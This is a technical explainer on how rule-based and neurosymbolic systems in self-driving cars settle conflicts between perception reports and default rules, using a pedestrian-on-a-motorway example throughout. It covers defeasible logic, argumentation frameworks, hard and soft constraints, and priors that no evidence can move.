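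prerequisite : justification / conclusion

If the supervisor believes the prerequisite, and the justification is consistent with everything it believes, it accepts the conclusion. Usually the justification and the conclusion are the same statement. "A report normally means a pedestrian" and "a motorway normally has no pedestrians" become:

- report : pedestrian / pedestrian
- motorway : no pedestrian / no pedestrian

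Suppose the car is on a motorway and the detector reports a pedestrian. If the supervisor starts with the first rule, it concludes that there is a pedestrian. It then can't apply the second rule, because "no pedestrian" is inconsistent with its beliefs. If it starts with the second rule, it concludes that there is no pedestrian and can't apply the first. Each order leads to an *extension*, a consistent set of beliefs to which no further default applies, and the two extensions contradict each other.

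Default logic doesn't rank the two extensions. A *credulous* supervisor picks one, so its belief about the pedestrian may depend on which rule the programmer listed first. A *sceptical* supervisor believes only what both extensions contain, so it has no belief about the pedestrian. That is safer, but it ignores that about 99% of the detector's reports on motorways are false.

Default logic also can't reason by cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a serious limitation. Suppose two motorways run side by side, and the supervisor can't tell from the map which one the car is on. It has a default for each motorway, and both conclude "no pedestrian". It still can't draw that conclusion, because it can't establish the prerequisite of either default.

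### Settling the conflict with a priority

The philosopher Donald Nute developed *defeasible logic*, which lets the designer rank conflicting rules. Antoniou, Billington and colleagues describe its five components in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*.

| Ingredient | Role | Motorway example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Beyond dispute | The detector has reported a pedestrian |
| Strict rule (→) | The conclusion always follows | pedestrian → road not clear |
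| Defeasible rule (⇒) | The conclusion normally follows | report ⇒ pedestrian |
| Defeater (⤳) | Can block a conclusion but never establish one | stopped vehicle ⤳ pedestrian |
| Superiority relation (>) | Determines which of two opposing rules wins | the motorway rule > the report rule |

The example needs two rules and a priority:

- r1: report ⇒ pedestrian
- r2: motorway ⇒ no pedestrian
- r2 > r1

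A statement is *defeasibly provable* if it follows from facts and strict rules alone, or if it meets three conditions:

1. Some strict or defeasible rule supports it, and the supervisor has proved that rule's premises.
2. The opposite statement does not follow from facts and strict rules alone.
3. Every rule for the opposite either has a premise that the supervisor can show to be unprovable, or loses to a stronger rule on the statement's own side whose premises the supervisor has proved.

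If we assume that the map is right, the derivation of "no pedestrian" goes as follows:

1. "Motorway" and "report" are facts, so the supervisor has proved both.
2. r2 supports "no pedestrian", and its premise is "motorway", so the first condition holds.
3. "Pedestrian" is not a fact and no strict rule leads to it, so the second condition holds.
4. The only rule for "pedestrian" is r1. Its premise is true, but r2 is stronger, so the third condition holds.
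5. The supervisor concludes that there is no pedestrian.

An attempt to prove "pedestrian" fails at the third condition because r1 does not beat r2. Without the priority, both proofs would fail and the supervisor would reach no conclusion either way.

#### A more specific rule

Now suppose a vehicle has stopped on the hard shoulder with its door open. The designer wants to add that a stopped vehicle on the hard shoulder means people may be on foot. Because of the word "may", this is a defeater:

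- r3: motorway, stopped vehicle ⤳ pedestrian

The supervisor now reaches no verdict. It can no longer prove "no pedestrian", because r2 does not beat r3. It can't prove "pedestrian" either, because r2 still opposes r1, and r3, as a defeater, can't help prove anything.

If the designer had made r3 a defeasible rule and ranked it above r2, the supervisor would infer a pedestrian beside every such vehicle, even without a report. By the earlier figures, it would be right only 1 time in 100. But a report from beside such a vehicle has a 91% chance of being true, which justifies one more rule:

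- r4: motorway, stopped vehicle, report ⇒ pedestrian
- r4 > r2

The supervisor can now prove "pedestrian", since r4 supports it and r2, the only rule against it, loses to r4.

#### Using the logic in a car

A designer should never rank a defeasible rule above a strict one. Antoniou and colleagues point out that when the supervisor has proved a strict rule's premises only defeasibly, the strict rule behaves like a defeasible one and can lose. Suppose the designer adds "motorway ⇒ road clear" and ranks it above "pedestrian → road not clear". After proving "pedestrian" with r4, the supervisor would conclude both that a pedestrian is ahead and that the road is clear.

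Defeasible logic is fast enough to run in a car. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that the time needed to find all conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the rule set. Antoniou and colleagues mention a program that handles hundreds of thousands of rules.

A paper in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023) also uses it for traffic rules, in a version with operators for obligation, prohibition and permission. These operators distinguish the ban on pedestrians from the prediction that none will be there.

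### Attacking the conclusion or the evidence

Suppose the detector reports a pedestrian when there is water on the camera lens. The water is a reason to distrust the report, but not a reason to think the road is empty. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways of defeating an inference. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. For example, an object that looks red is normally red, but under purely red light its appearance doesn't show what colour it is, though it may still be red.

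Likelihood ratios show the same difference. Rebutting evidence has a ratio below 1, so it lowers the odds that a pedestrian is there. An undercutter brings the report's own ratio closer to 1. If that ratio reaches 1, the odds return to what they were before the report.

What the supervisor should then believe depends on its other evidence:

- On a town street, where no rule predicts whether anyone is ahead, it should suspend judgement.
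- On an ordinary stretch of motorway, r2 still applies, so it should go on believing that the road is empty.
- Beside the stopped vehicle, r3 blocks r2, and the water disables r1 and r4 because both rely on the report. It should suspend judgement here too.

Nute's defeaters are a poor way to represent water on the camera. *On resolving conflicts between arguments* (2022) represents an undercutter as the negation of a particular rule and contrasts it with Nute's defeater, which opposes a conclusion. Suppose the car's radar also detects a person. If the designer writes "water ⤳ no pedestrian", the defeater opposes every rule for "pedestrian", including the radar's. Unless the designer ranks the radar rule above the defeater, the water can make the supervisor suppress a correct radar report. Undercutters would disable only the rules that rely on the camera.

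According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, default logic in its original form can't express undercutting. The "working normally" assumptions used in diagnosis can express it, and the designer only has to add a rule that water on the lens makes the detector abnormal.

Undercutting also conflicts with AGM revision. "There is water on the lens" contradicts nothing the supervisor believes, so the vacuity postulate requires it to add that statement and keep all its other beliefs. But if it believed the pedestrian was there only because of the camera, it should now give up that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that there is no good reason to keep this requirement when beliefs rest on default rules.

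### Working out which arguments survive

An undercutter can itself come under attack, for example if a wiper had already cleared the lens before the report. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, gave a general way to work out what survives. An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments together with a list of which ones attack which. The motorway example has five:

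- A: The detector reports a pedestrian, so a pedestrian is there.
- B: This is a motorway, so no pedestrian is there.
- C: A vehicle has stopped on the hard shoulder, so the motorway rule may not apply here.
- D: There is water on the lens, so the report doesn't show that a pedestrian is there.
- E: A wiper cleared the lens before the report, so there was no water on it.

The most cautious solution is the *grounded extension*. To compute it, the supervisor accepts every argument that has no attackers and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It then accepts every argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Any remaining arguments are undecided.

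| Attacks | Accepted arguments | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| A and B attack each other | None | None |
| B has priority, so only B attacks A | B | No pedestrian |
| C also attacks B | A, C | Pedestrian |
| D also attacks A | C, D | None |
| E also attacks D | A, C, E | Pedestrian |

In the third row, nothing attacks C, so the supervisor accepts it and rejects B. That removes A's only attacker, so the supervisor also accepts A. C *defends* A even though C is no evidence that anyone is there. The result with r3 was different because r3 opposed only the conclusion of r2, and r2 could still block r1, whereas C disables the motorway rule entirely. Given the 91% figure, accepting the pedestrian is the better answer.

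The first row repeats the conflict between the two defaults. Dung also defined a *preferred extension*, which is a set of arguments that don't attack one another, that counterattacks all its attackers, and that can't be enlarged without losing one of these properties. The first row has two, {A} and {B}, which match the two extensions in default logic. In *Nonmonotonic Logic*, Straßer (2025) shows more generally how to translate between argumentation and other families of nonmonotonic logic.

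Dung's framework doesn't specify where attacks come from, but a system called ASPIC+ builds them from rules and premises. In *A General Account of Argumentation with Preferences* (2018), a priority can cancel an ordinary rebuttal but never an undercut. So the priority in the second row could stop A from attacking B, but no priority could stop the water from undercutting A.

ASPIC+ also has *undermining*, an attack on a premise, which is how E attacks D. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) explains that ASPIC+ separates ordinary premises, which arguments can attack, from axioms, which they can't.

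An argument can attack itself. Suppose the detector becomes unreliable near road works, and the only evidence of road works is a report from that detector. If the report is true, it is unreliable. In Pollock's view, the supervisor should reject such an argument and not let it defeat any others. In the grounded extension, however, an argument attacked only by itself is undecided, and so is any other argument it attacks, unless an accepted argument defeats that other argument. A report of road works that the supervisor never accepts could therefore stop it from accepting a report of a pedestrian.

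### Where the priorities come from

All these verdicts depend on priorities that the designer sets by hand, like entrenchment in AGM revision. The right priority depends on error rates that don't appear in the rules. With the detector in the running example, r2 should take priority over r1. With a detector that gave a false report in only 1 of 1,000,000 situations, a single report would make a pedestrian about 90% likely, and r1 should take priority. If the designer installed the better detector without changing the priorities, most of the reports the supervisor rejected would be true.

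*Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012) studies how to change a system's conclusions by changing its priorities, which helps once someone knows which conclusions were wrong. Gould and Toni (2025) instead learn from data in *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning*, treating each training example as an argument for its own label. Their system learns how strongly the examples support or attack one another while it trains the neural networks that extract features. But real pedestrians on motorways are so rare that the training data may contain no examples of them, and so no arguments for that case.

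#### Specificity

Many systems give priority to the rule with the more specific conditions. This would rank r4 above r2, because r4 applies only to motorways with a stopped vehicle and a report. *A flexible framework for defeasible logics* notes that a designer can derive such priorities from the structure of a network of categories. But specificity can't settle the original conflict between r1 and r2. Some reports come from other roads and most motorway situations produce no report, so neither rule is a special case of the other.

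Pollock rejected specificity as a general principle but accepted it for statistics. If most As are Bs, but most As that are Cs are not, then we should expect something that is both A and C not to be B. For example, most of the detector's reports may be true across all roads, even though most of its reports from motorways are false and most from beside a stopped vehicle are true. This gives the designer a reason for each priority, but the designer then needs to know the frequencies, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

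A more specific rule can be less reliable. A rule for "motorway, heavy rain, stopped van" is more specific than r2, but it may be based on three incidents, while r2 is based on millions of ordinary drives. A designer should let the narrower rule override the broader one only if enough data supports it.

Some systems build in specificity by giving each possible world the lowest rank that the default rules allow. A side effect is the *drowning problem*, in which an exception to one rule disables other rules with the same condition. Suppose motorways normally have no pedestrians and normally have no oncoming traffic. Once the supervisor accepts that a pedestrian is present, it can no longer conclude that there is no oncoming traffic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a growing consensus that this isn't a fault to fix. That view seems sensible for the motorway, because a crash could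 both put people on foot and leave vehicles facing the wrong way.

#### Adding up weak evidence

In defeasible logic, several weak rules cannot combine to defeat a stronger one. Antoniou and colleagues describe the rules for and against a conclusion as two teams, where a team wins only if each opposing rule is weaker than some rule on its own side. If r2 is stronger than the rule for each sensor, the supervisor will reject the conclusion that a pedestrian is present however many sensors report one, even though two independent reports make a pedestrian 90% likely in the running example.

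The designer could add a stronger rule for two matching reports. But with ten kinds of evidence, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more, and each might need its own rule and priority.

*Possibilistic logic* gives each rule an explicit degree of certainty. A chain of rules is only as certain as its least certain rule, and a conclusion supported by several separate arguments is as certain as the strongest one. Two arguments of strength 0.6 therefore still give only 0.6, but copies of the same report can't inflate the result.

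Other systems do add weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Joohyung Lee and Yi Wang that attaches weights to the rules of a logic program and turns their sums into probabilities. If the weights are natural logarithms of the odds, the motorway prior contributes −11.5 and each independent report adds 6.9. One report gives a total of −4.6, which is a probability of about 1%, and two give +2.3, or about 90%. This is Bayes' rule in another form, so it needs the same error rates and the same independence between reports.

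Weights also allow partial undercutting. John Horty treats an undercutter as a rule that lowers another rule's weight and disables that rule if its weight falls below a threshold. In the earlier example, fog reduced a report's likelihood ratio from 950 to 95, which lowers its weight from 6.9 to 4.6. An undercutter without weights could only discard the report or leave it at full strength.

Too much scepticism causes a different problem. Suppose the police report one person on foot somewhere along 100 stretches of motorway. The default "nobody is here" can't be true of all 100, and there is no reason to doubt it more for one stretch than another. Under Pollock's principle of *collective defeat*, the supervisor suspends judgement about every stretch, even though 99 of them have nobody on foot. *Limitations of Skeptical Default Reasoning* (2013) discusses the objection that almost any inductive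 inference can be turned into a lottery paradox like this one. A supervisor always has good reason to think that someone is on foot on a motorway, which could disable the default everywhere.

### Default rules and learned perception

Recent systems combine such rules with neural networks. In *Object-Centric Neuro-Argumentative Learning*, Jacob, Kori and colleagues (2025) use a network to turn an image into facts about the objects in it, then learn an argumentation framework over those facts.

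*Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* (Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests handwritten default rules in a driving simulator. Neural networks identify red lights and track what nearby vehicles are doing. If a group of vehicles is crossing the junction in front of the car, one rule infers that the car's own light is red. If several vehicles change lanes at the same place, another rule infers a hidden obstacle, unless there is another explanation, such as a junction. An earlier paper, *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025), argues that experts can update rules like these without retraining the networks.

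The rules improved accuracy on traffic lights in all eight recordings of the main test. The largest gain was from 26% to 81% and the smallest from 35% to 41%. But the detector was very poor without them. In the recording where it was right 26% of the time, reversing each of its answers would have made it right 74% of the time.

The combined system scored 100% on stopped vehicles that blocked the road. However, every frame contained an obstruction, so a program that always reported one would also have scored 100%, and the test couldn't measure false alarms.

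A harder test used animals that weren't in the network's training data. To save computation, the rules ran only when the network's uncertainty was high, so they couldn't correct its confident mistakes. The network alone found none of the animals, while the combined system found 29% in one town and 33% in another, with no false alarms.

When the rules and the network disagreed, Kimbrell and colleagues always used the rules' answer, even though the rules were sometimes only 70% accurate. In these tests, that mostly helped the car detect red lights and obstacles that the network had missed. But with a rule like "motorways normally have no pedestrians", the same policy would make the car ignore people the network had correctly detected.

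## What neurosymbolic systems do when the two sides disagree

Systems that combine a neural network with explicit rules differ in which side prevails when the two conflict. In some, the rules always override the network. In others, a rule only makes conflicting outputs less likely, or the system corrects only the outputs that a learned error detector has flagged. Most experiments on these systems measure whether rules improve overall accuracy, and most use rules that are never false. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about a rule like "there are no pedestrians on motorways", which is usually true but can be false.

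### Deleting what the rules forbid

*Hard conditioning* deletes every output that breaks a rule and rescales the others so that their probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a network assigns an object on the motorway probabilities of 0.90 for "pedestrian", 0.08 for "debris" and 0.02 for "nothing". If a rule forbids "pedestrian", the remaining probabilities add up to 0.10, and dividing each by 0.10 gives 0.80 for "debris" and 0.20 for "nothing".

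In general, for an output y and a set of rules κ,

P(y | κ) = P(y) ÷ P(κ) if y obeys the rules, and 0 if it doesn't

where P(κ) is the total probability that the network gives to outputs that obey the rules.

The system now reports debris with 80% probability, although the network gave debris only 8%. It would report the same if the network had given pedestrian 99.9%, debris 0.08% and nothing 0.02%, so no image, however clear, could make it report a pedestrian. Anyone who sees only the rescaled figures can't tell that the network detected a person. The deleted probability measures how strongly the network and the rule conflict, so a designer who uses this method should at least record it.

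A designer can apply conditioning both during and after training, or only after. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, recommend applying it only after training, partly because the designer can then change the rules without retraining the network. They also prove that conditioning a trained network never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Conditioning deletes only outputs that break the rules, so if correct outputs always obey the rules and the network's most probable output is correct, that output remains the most probable.

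Ledaguenel and colleagues define a dataset so that every correct answer obeys the rules, and the proof depends on this assumption. A real pedestrian on a motorway violates it. If the network correctly reports one, conditioning on the rules always makes the answer wrong.

Designers can try to satisfy the assumption by checking each rule against data. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) did this in *ROAD-R* for 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. They wrote an initial list of rules, removed the redundant ones and kept only those that the ground-truth labels never violated. That left 243 rules, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time". They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move both towards and away from the car at once, because some labels were wrong and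 violated it.

This check removes rules that are often false, but it can easily miss one that is rarely false. The videos add up to about three hours, or 3,500 situations of three seconds each. If they had all shown motorways, with a pedestrian in 1 of 100,000 situations, there would be about a 97% chance that no pedestrian appeared and the motorway rule passed the check.

The rules that passed improved detection slightly. Without them, six detection models broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. Using the rules in both training and output removed every violation and raised the best model's detection score from 30.8 to 31.8 out of 100.

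### Penalising instead of deleting

A *soft constraint* makes it costly to break a rule but doesn't forbid it. One kind acts only during training. *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* (2024) calls this approach regularisation and contrasts it with conditioning. A common version, the *semantic loss*, adds a penalty to the error that training tries to reduce:

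penalty = −λ × log P(κ)

The designer chooses λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. In the example above, P(κ) is 0.10, so the penalty is 2.3λ. If the network had given "pedestrian" a probability of only 0.50, the penalty would be 0.7λ. Training therefore teaches the network to give less probability to outputs that break the rules. Nothing checks the outputs after training, so the network can still report a pedestrian and the system will accept the report.

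When a rule has exceptions, however, this kind of training could make the perceiver suppress them. The penalty applies to every motorway image, while labelled pictures of real motorway pedestrians, which would counteract it, are extremely rare, so the network could learn to give people on motorways low scores. The supervisor would then receive no report and have no conflict to resolve. If a report did arrive, the supervisor might count the same prior twice, once through the lowered score and again in its own calculation.

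Other soft constraints also act when the system chooses its output. In Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, each rule has a weight, and the system multiplies the network's probability for a possible world by

exp(−β × the total weight of the rules that the world breaks)

where β sets the overall strength of the rules. The formula also allows for partial violations. If β is 0, the soft rules have no effect, and as β grows without limit, they become hard. With β = 1, breaking a single rule of weight 3 multiplies a world's probability by about 1/20. The table applies this factor to the motorway object and rescales the results.

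| | Pedestrian | Debris | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output for the original image | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| After a hard rule | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After a soft rule | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Network's output for a clearer image | 0.999 | 0.0008 | 0.0002 |
| After a hard rule | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| After a soft rule | 0.98 | 0.016 | 0.004 |

Under the soft rule, the system chooses debris for the original image but pedestrian for the clearer one. This result depends on the rule's weight, and the designer can calculate a suitable weight from frequencies. If the network's scores are calibrated on images in which one in ten objects is a pedestrian, the correct factor for the motorway is about 1/11,000. The probability of a pedestrian is then 0.08% for the original image and 8% for the clearer one. Further evidence can raise both probabilities, whereas under the hard rule the probability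 stays at 0 because multiplying 0 by any likelihood ratio gives 0.

### Correcting the network by abduction

*Abduction* is reasoning from an observation to something that would explain it, as in the diagnosis of faulty assumptions described earlier. *Abductive learning* uses it to correct a network's outputs during training. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) sets out the usual cycle:

- The network labels the parts of an input, such as the digits in a picture of a sum.
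- A reasoning module checks whether these labels and the rules together imply the known answer.
- If they don't, the module finds the sets of labels that do and picks the one that the network considers most probable.
- The network trains on the corrected labels as if they were true, and the cycle repeats.

Often several sets of labels give the right answer. If the module picks a wrong set, the network trains on it, and later rounds can reinforce the error. A false rule could do the same damage. If the training data included a real pedestrian on a motorway, a module that held the motorway rule might change the label to "debris", and the network would then learn to classify a person on foot as debris.

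#### The reflection vector

Finding which labels to correct used to be very slow, because the system had to try many combinations and check each one against the rules. *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) avoids this search with a method called ABL-Refl. Along with its answer, the network produces a *reflection vector*, which marks each part of the answer with a 1 if it suspects an error and a 0 otherwise. The system keeps the unflagged parts and blanks the flagged ones, which a symbolic solver then fills in from the rules.

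Nobody labels the correct flags in advance. Instead, the training signal comes from the rules:

reward = consistency after blanking − consistency before blanking

In Sudoku, no digit may appear twice in any row, column or 3×3 box. A board earns one point for each row, column and box without duplicates, and ten more if the whole board is consistent. The network could easily remove contradictions by blanking the whole board, so a second part of the signal penalises it for flagging more than about a fifth of the board.

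After training on 20,000 puzzles, ABL-Refl solved 97.4% of 1,000 new ones. Three rival methods solved 73% to 77%, and the same network without correction solved 56%. But the symbolic solver alone solved all 1,000 in almost the same time, so these puzzles didn't need a network.

Puzzles made of handwritten digits are a better test because the solver can't process images. Hu and colleagues first combined the solver with a separate network that classified 99.6% of digits correctly. If its errors are independent, such a network misclassifies at least one of the 81 images on about 28% of boards. The solver can't revise a misclassified digit and may then find no solution. This combination completed only 67.8% of the boards. ABL-Refl, which can blank the misclassified digit, completed 93.5% when its image network was pretrained.

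Low confidence was a less reliable sign of the network's errors than the reflection vector. When the researchers blanked the fifth of the board the network was least confident about, they caught 83% of its errors and completed only 64% of the boards. The reflection vector caught 99% of the errors. The driving-simulator system of Kimbrell and colleagues had a similar weakness, because it consulted its rules only when the network was uncertain.

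These results don't carry over to rules with exceptions. Sudoku's rules are never false, so an inconsistency always means an error. On the motorway, blanking "pedestrian" would improve consistency even if a pedestrian was there. ABL-Refl trains its flags with signals from the rules, not from labelled examples, so a labelled picture of a real motorway pedestrian wouldn't directly teach the network to keep the report.

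More recent systems apply the reasoning after training, when the perceiver is in use. *Neurosymbolic Visual Reasoning for Ambiguity Resolution* (Brody, 2025) describes a system that reasons about what it has seen and can change its judgement as a result. The system was better than its underlying vision model at distinguishing real objects from artificial ones, a task related to telling a person from a picture of a person on a lorry.

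### Learning when the network is wrong

A designer can have a program learn when a particular network tends to make mistakes, instead of stating what can't happen in the world. An *error-detection rule* says that if the network gives an object a certain label and some condition holds, the label is wrong. *Error Detection and Constraint Recovery in Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification without Prior Knowledge* (Kricheli, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that learns these conditions from the network's training data. For each label, the program adds one condition at a time and keeps the set that best identifies errors.

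It measures this with the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall in a single number between 0 and 1. For flagged errors,

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (all flags + all errors)

In one test, a network labelled pictures of military vehicles both by broad type, such as "tank", and by model, such as "T-72". A separate program wasn't given a list of which models were tanks, but it could learn that "tank" is an error when the model label isn't a kind of tank. Its rules detected errors slightly better than a neural network trained for the purpose (F1 of 0.83 versus 0.80). When Kricheli and colleagues used the rules to retrain the vision network, its accuracy at identifying vehicle models rose from 54% to 62%, and the share of images with contradictory labels fell from 7.8% to 5.4%.

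On the motorway, the same method could learn to suppress every pedestrian report. In ten million situations, the detector in the running example issues about 10,000 false reports and 95 true ones. The rule "a report of a pedestrian on a motorway is an error" flags all 10,095, so it rejects every real pedestrian the detector finds. Its F1 score is still 2 × 10,000 ÷ (10,095 + 10,000), or 0.995, and a program looking for the highest score would find few better rules.

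Once a rule has flagged a label, the system may also need to replace it. Shakarian and colleagues explain why choosing a replacement is harder than finding the error. Relabelling the flagged objects lowers the precision of the new class if they belong to that class less often than the network's existing reports of it are right. Suppose 80% of the network's reports of debris are right, but only 30% of the objects it wrongly calls pedestrians are debris. Relabelling all of those objects as debris would lower the precision of the debris reports below 80%.

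Hard conditioning makes this kind of replacement automatically. After deleting "pedestrian", the system reports the most probable remaining label, even if the network gave it a low probability. A supervisor that rejects "pedestrian" would often do better to record an unknown object.

### Choosing among several detectors

With several detectors, a supervisor also has to choose whose outputs to accept. In the study of aerial images described earlier, Leiva and colleagues treat this choice as an optimisation problem:

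maximise the number of labels assigned to objects, subject to inconsistency ≤ δ

The program accepts or rejects each detector's predictions separately for each class, so it might accept the fog detector's pedestrian predictions but not its vehicle predictions. Each domain rule is applied to each object, and inconsistency is the share of these checks that the resulting labels fail. The designer sets δ, the *inconsistency budget*, between 0 and 1.

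Suppose the fog detector reports ten pedestrians, and detectors that the program has already accepted label two of them as vehicles. Accepting the ten pedestrian labels would add two conflicts. The program can accept them if the budget allows two more conflicts. Otherwise, it must leave them out or drop other outputs. The program maximises the number of labels so that it rejects as little as possible, on the assumption that well-trained detectors are mostly right. If an object still has two labels at the end, the system keeps the one with the higher confidence.

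The researchers trained six detectors, each on simulated images from one condition: rain, snow, fog, falling leaves, dust or clear weather. They then tested them on 15 sets of images that mixed these conditions at different strengths. An exact version of the method beat the best single detector in every set, with average relative gains of 13.6% in F1 and 16.6% in accuracy. In absolute terms, average F1 rose only from about 0.42 to 0.47, and in one of the hardest sets it rose from 0.18 to 0.21. The best inconsistency budgets were typically between 0.1 and 0.3, so allowing some inconsistency generally worked better than allowing none.

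#### Error cues without domain knowledge

The error rules in that study used clues that people had devised, such as whether a pedestrian's box lay on a street or had an unusual size for its class. Some require information that may not exist for a new place, such as a map of which parts of the image are street. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (Leiva, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a clue from the detector itself.

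A detector represents each object as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. For each of the four classes, the researchers group the points from the training images into three clusters and record each cluster's centre. For a new detection, they measure the distance from its point to each of the 12 centres, and a small classifier turns these distances into a probability that the label is wrong. An error rule applies when this probability passes a threshold.

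On the test sets used to compare the two kinds of clue, the final F1 scores differed by less than 0.002, but the clues identified almost entirely different errors. In one comparison, only about 5% of the flagged detections were flagged by both kinds of clue. Combining the two sets of rules lowered the F1 score slightly because it removed more correct detections.

The researchers also tested corrupted labels. For each object, with a chosen probability, they made three of the six detectors report the same wrong label. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the 15 test sets. Majority voting picks the most common label among the detectors that reported the object.

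| Share of objects with corrupted labels | Best single detector | Majority vote | Abductive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 |

The abductive method is no better than voting on clean images, but its performance drops less as the corruption increases. In the earlier study, voting did far worse than the best single detector. The results may differ because the votes were counted differently. In the 2026 study, a version of voting that counted "no detection" as a vote had an F1 of only 0.46 on clean images.

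A further test used two detectors, one for ordinary colour images and one for infrared. They almost never gave the same object different labels, so the abductive method had almost nothing to resolve and produced the same results as voting. Its F1 was 0.67, slightly below the 0.68 of the infrared detector alone. It found 58% of objects, compared with 56% for the infrared detector, but its precision was 79%, compared with 87%.

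In the main aerial test, Leiva and colleagues used the correct labels to remove every detection that matched no real object before they combined the detectors. A car on the road doesn't have those labels. False reports on an empty motorway also match no real object, so the aerial scores don't show how well the method would reject them. The researchers list finding such detections without the correct labels as future work.

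Both studies also use almost no knowledge of the world to judge consistency. Their domain rules only forbid an object from belonging to two classes at once. If all six detectors reported a pedestrian on a motorway, that would not be inconsistent, and the system could accept the report. The studies therefore test how to settle disagreements between detectors, rather than between a detector and a rule about what should be in the scene.

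A designer could add the motorway rule to the domain rules, so that each accepted pedestrian uses up part of the inconsistency budget. But all the objects in a batch share that budget, so whether the system accepts a pedestrian could depend on how many unrelated conflicts it has found, such as one over whether a distant shape is a vehicle or a building site.

### Experiments with faulty rules

A few recent experiments use incomplete or false rules. They measure how this affects accuracy or what the network learns, but not how often a system rejects a true anomaly.

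*The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) shows that an imperfect set of rules can distort perception. One of its tests is to work out how people in a short text are related. In one example, Gemini, a general-purpose AI model, identified the stated relationships correctly, but the reasoning program was too limited and derived the wrong answer from them. A network trained through the same program got the right answer by producing a false fact, that Benjamin was Timothy's son. Its training had rewarded right answers, which the program could sometimes reach only from false facts.

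Kricheli and colleagues tested rules learned from faulty data. They removed some vehicle models from the training labels and relabeled pictures of those vehicles as other models. As they removed more vehicle models, the program recovered fewer of the correct constraints and found fewer errors, but its performance declined gradually.

Hard rules can fail much more suddenly. Song and Hoehndorf prove that a single false hard rule is enough to cause failure if it excludes something that really happens. In their example, a network learns to recognise red and green lights, and a correct rule says that both can't be on together. If a false rule also says that one of them must be on, the rules exclude the correct answer for an image with both lights off. That answer gets a probability of 0, and the network can't learn from the image.

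They also prove that an error in soft rules can change the probability of any possible world only by a limited factor, but that limit can be large. If β is 1 and the error changes a world's penalty by up to 3, its probability could change by a factor of about 400.

One experiment compares hard and soft versions of a rule that isn't always true. A network receives images of three binary digits, a, b and d, and is trained only on whether the formula "(a and b) or not d" is true. The rule allows only three of the eight possible combinations of digits, but some training examples break it. The table shows how well the networks recognised the individual digits.

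| Use of the rule | F1 for the digits | Accuracy on the formula |
|---|---|---|
| None (two methods) | 0.78 | 99.9% or more |
| Soft | 0.78 | 99.99% |
| Hard | 0.52 | 99.97% |

The soft rule made no real difference, while the hard version did much worse. The comparison isn't exact, because the hard version was adapted from a different method and the other scores varied a lot between runs. Checking only the final answers would not have revealed a problem, because the network had learned to get the formula right while misreading the digits. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

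On real driving images, the difference between hard and soft rules was smaller. Networks trained to choose whether the car should stop or go forward recognised six features of the scene with an F1 score of 0.36 under soft traffic rules and 0.33 under hard ones. All the methods chose the right action about 77% of the time.

Soft rules are also seriously vulnerable to systematic errors. When Song and Hoehndorf randomly deleted soft rules in a handwritten-digit addition task, performance fell gradually. When they instead added a false rule designed to favour a particular wrong interpretation, the system moved towards that interpretation as they increased the rule's weight. The motorway rule is more like this added rule than a random deletion, because its errors all favour the conclusion that nobody is there.

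The choice of score can also hide a faulty rule. *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* (2025), a study of how to speed up abductive learning, acknowledges that knowledge bases are usually incomplete and that wrong rules can make learning fail however good the algorithm is. It concludes that researchers should mainly measure how closely the trained network agrees with the knowledge base. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a network that agreed perfectly with the motorway rule would never report a pedestrian on a motorway.

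## How a confident prior hides a true anomaly

A supervisor can combine reports with its prior knowledge correctly and still never conclude that a real pedestrian is present. Its prior may assign pedestrians zero probability, or a filter may remove surprising readings before the calculation starts. The perceiver can also report what is usually there instead of the unusual thing that is there, so the supervisor receives no report that conflicts with its prior.

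### Priors that no evidence can move

If the prior odds of a pedestrian are 0, Bayes' rule leaves them at 0 after any number of reports. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this with the logarithm of the odds, which is infinite at a probability of exactly 0 or 1. Each report shifts the logarithm by a finite amount, so no finite number of reports can move the probability to or from 0 or 1. An infinite rank likewise stays infinite.

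Statisticians call the advice to avoid such priors *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule makes an exception for statements that are true or false by logic alone, such as definitions.

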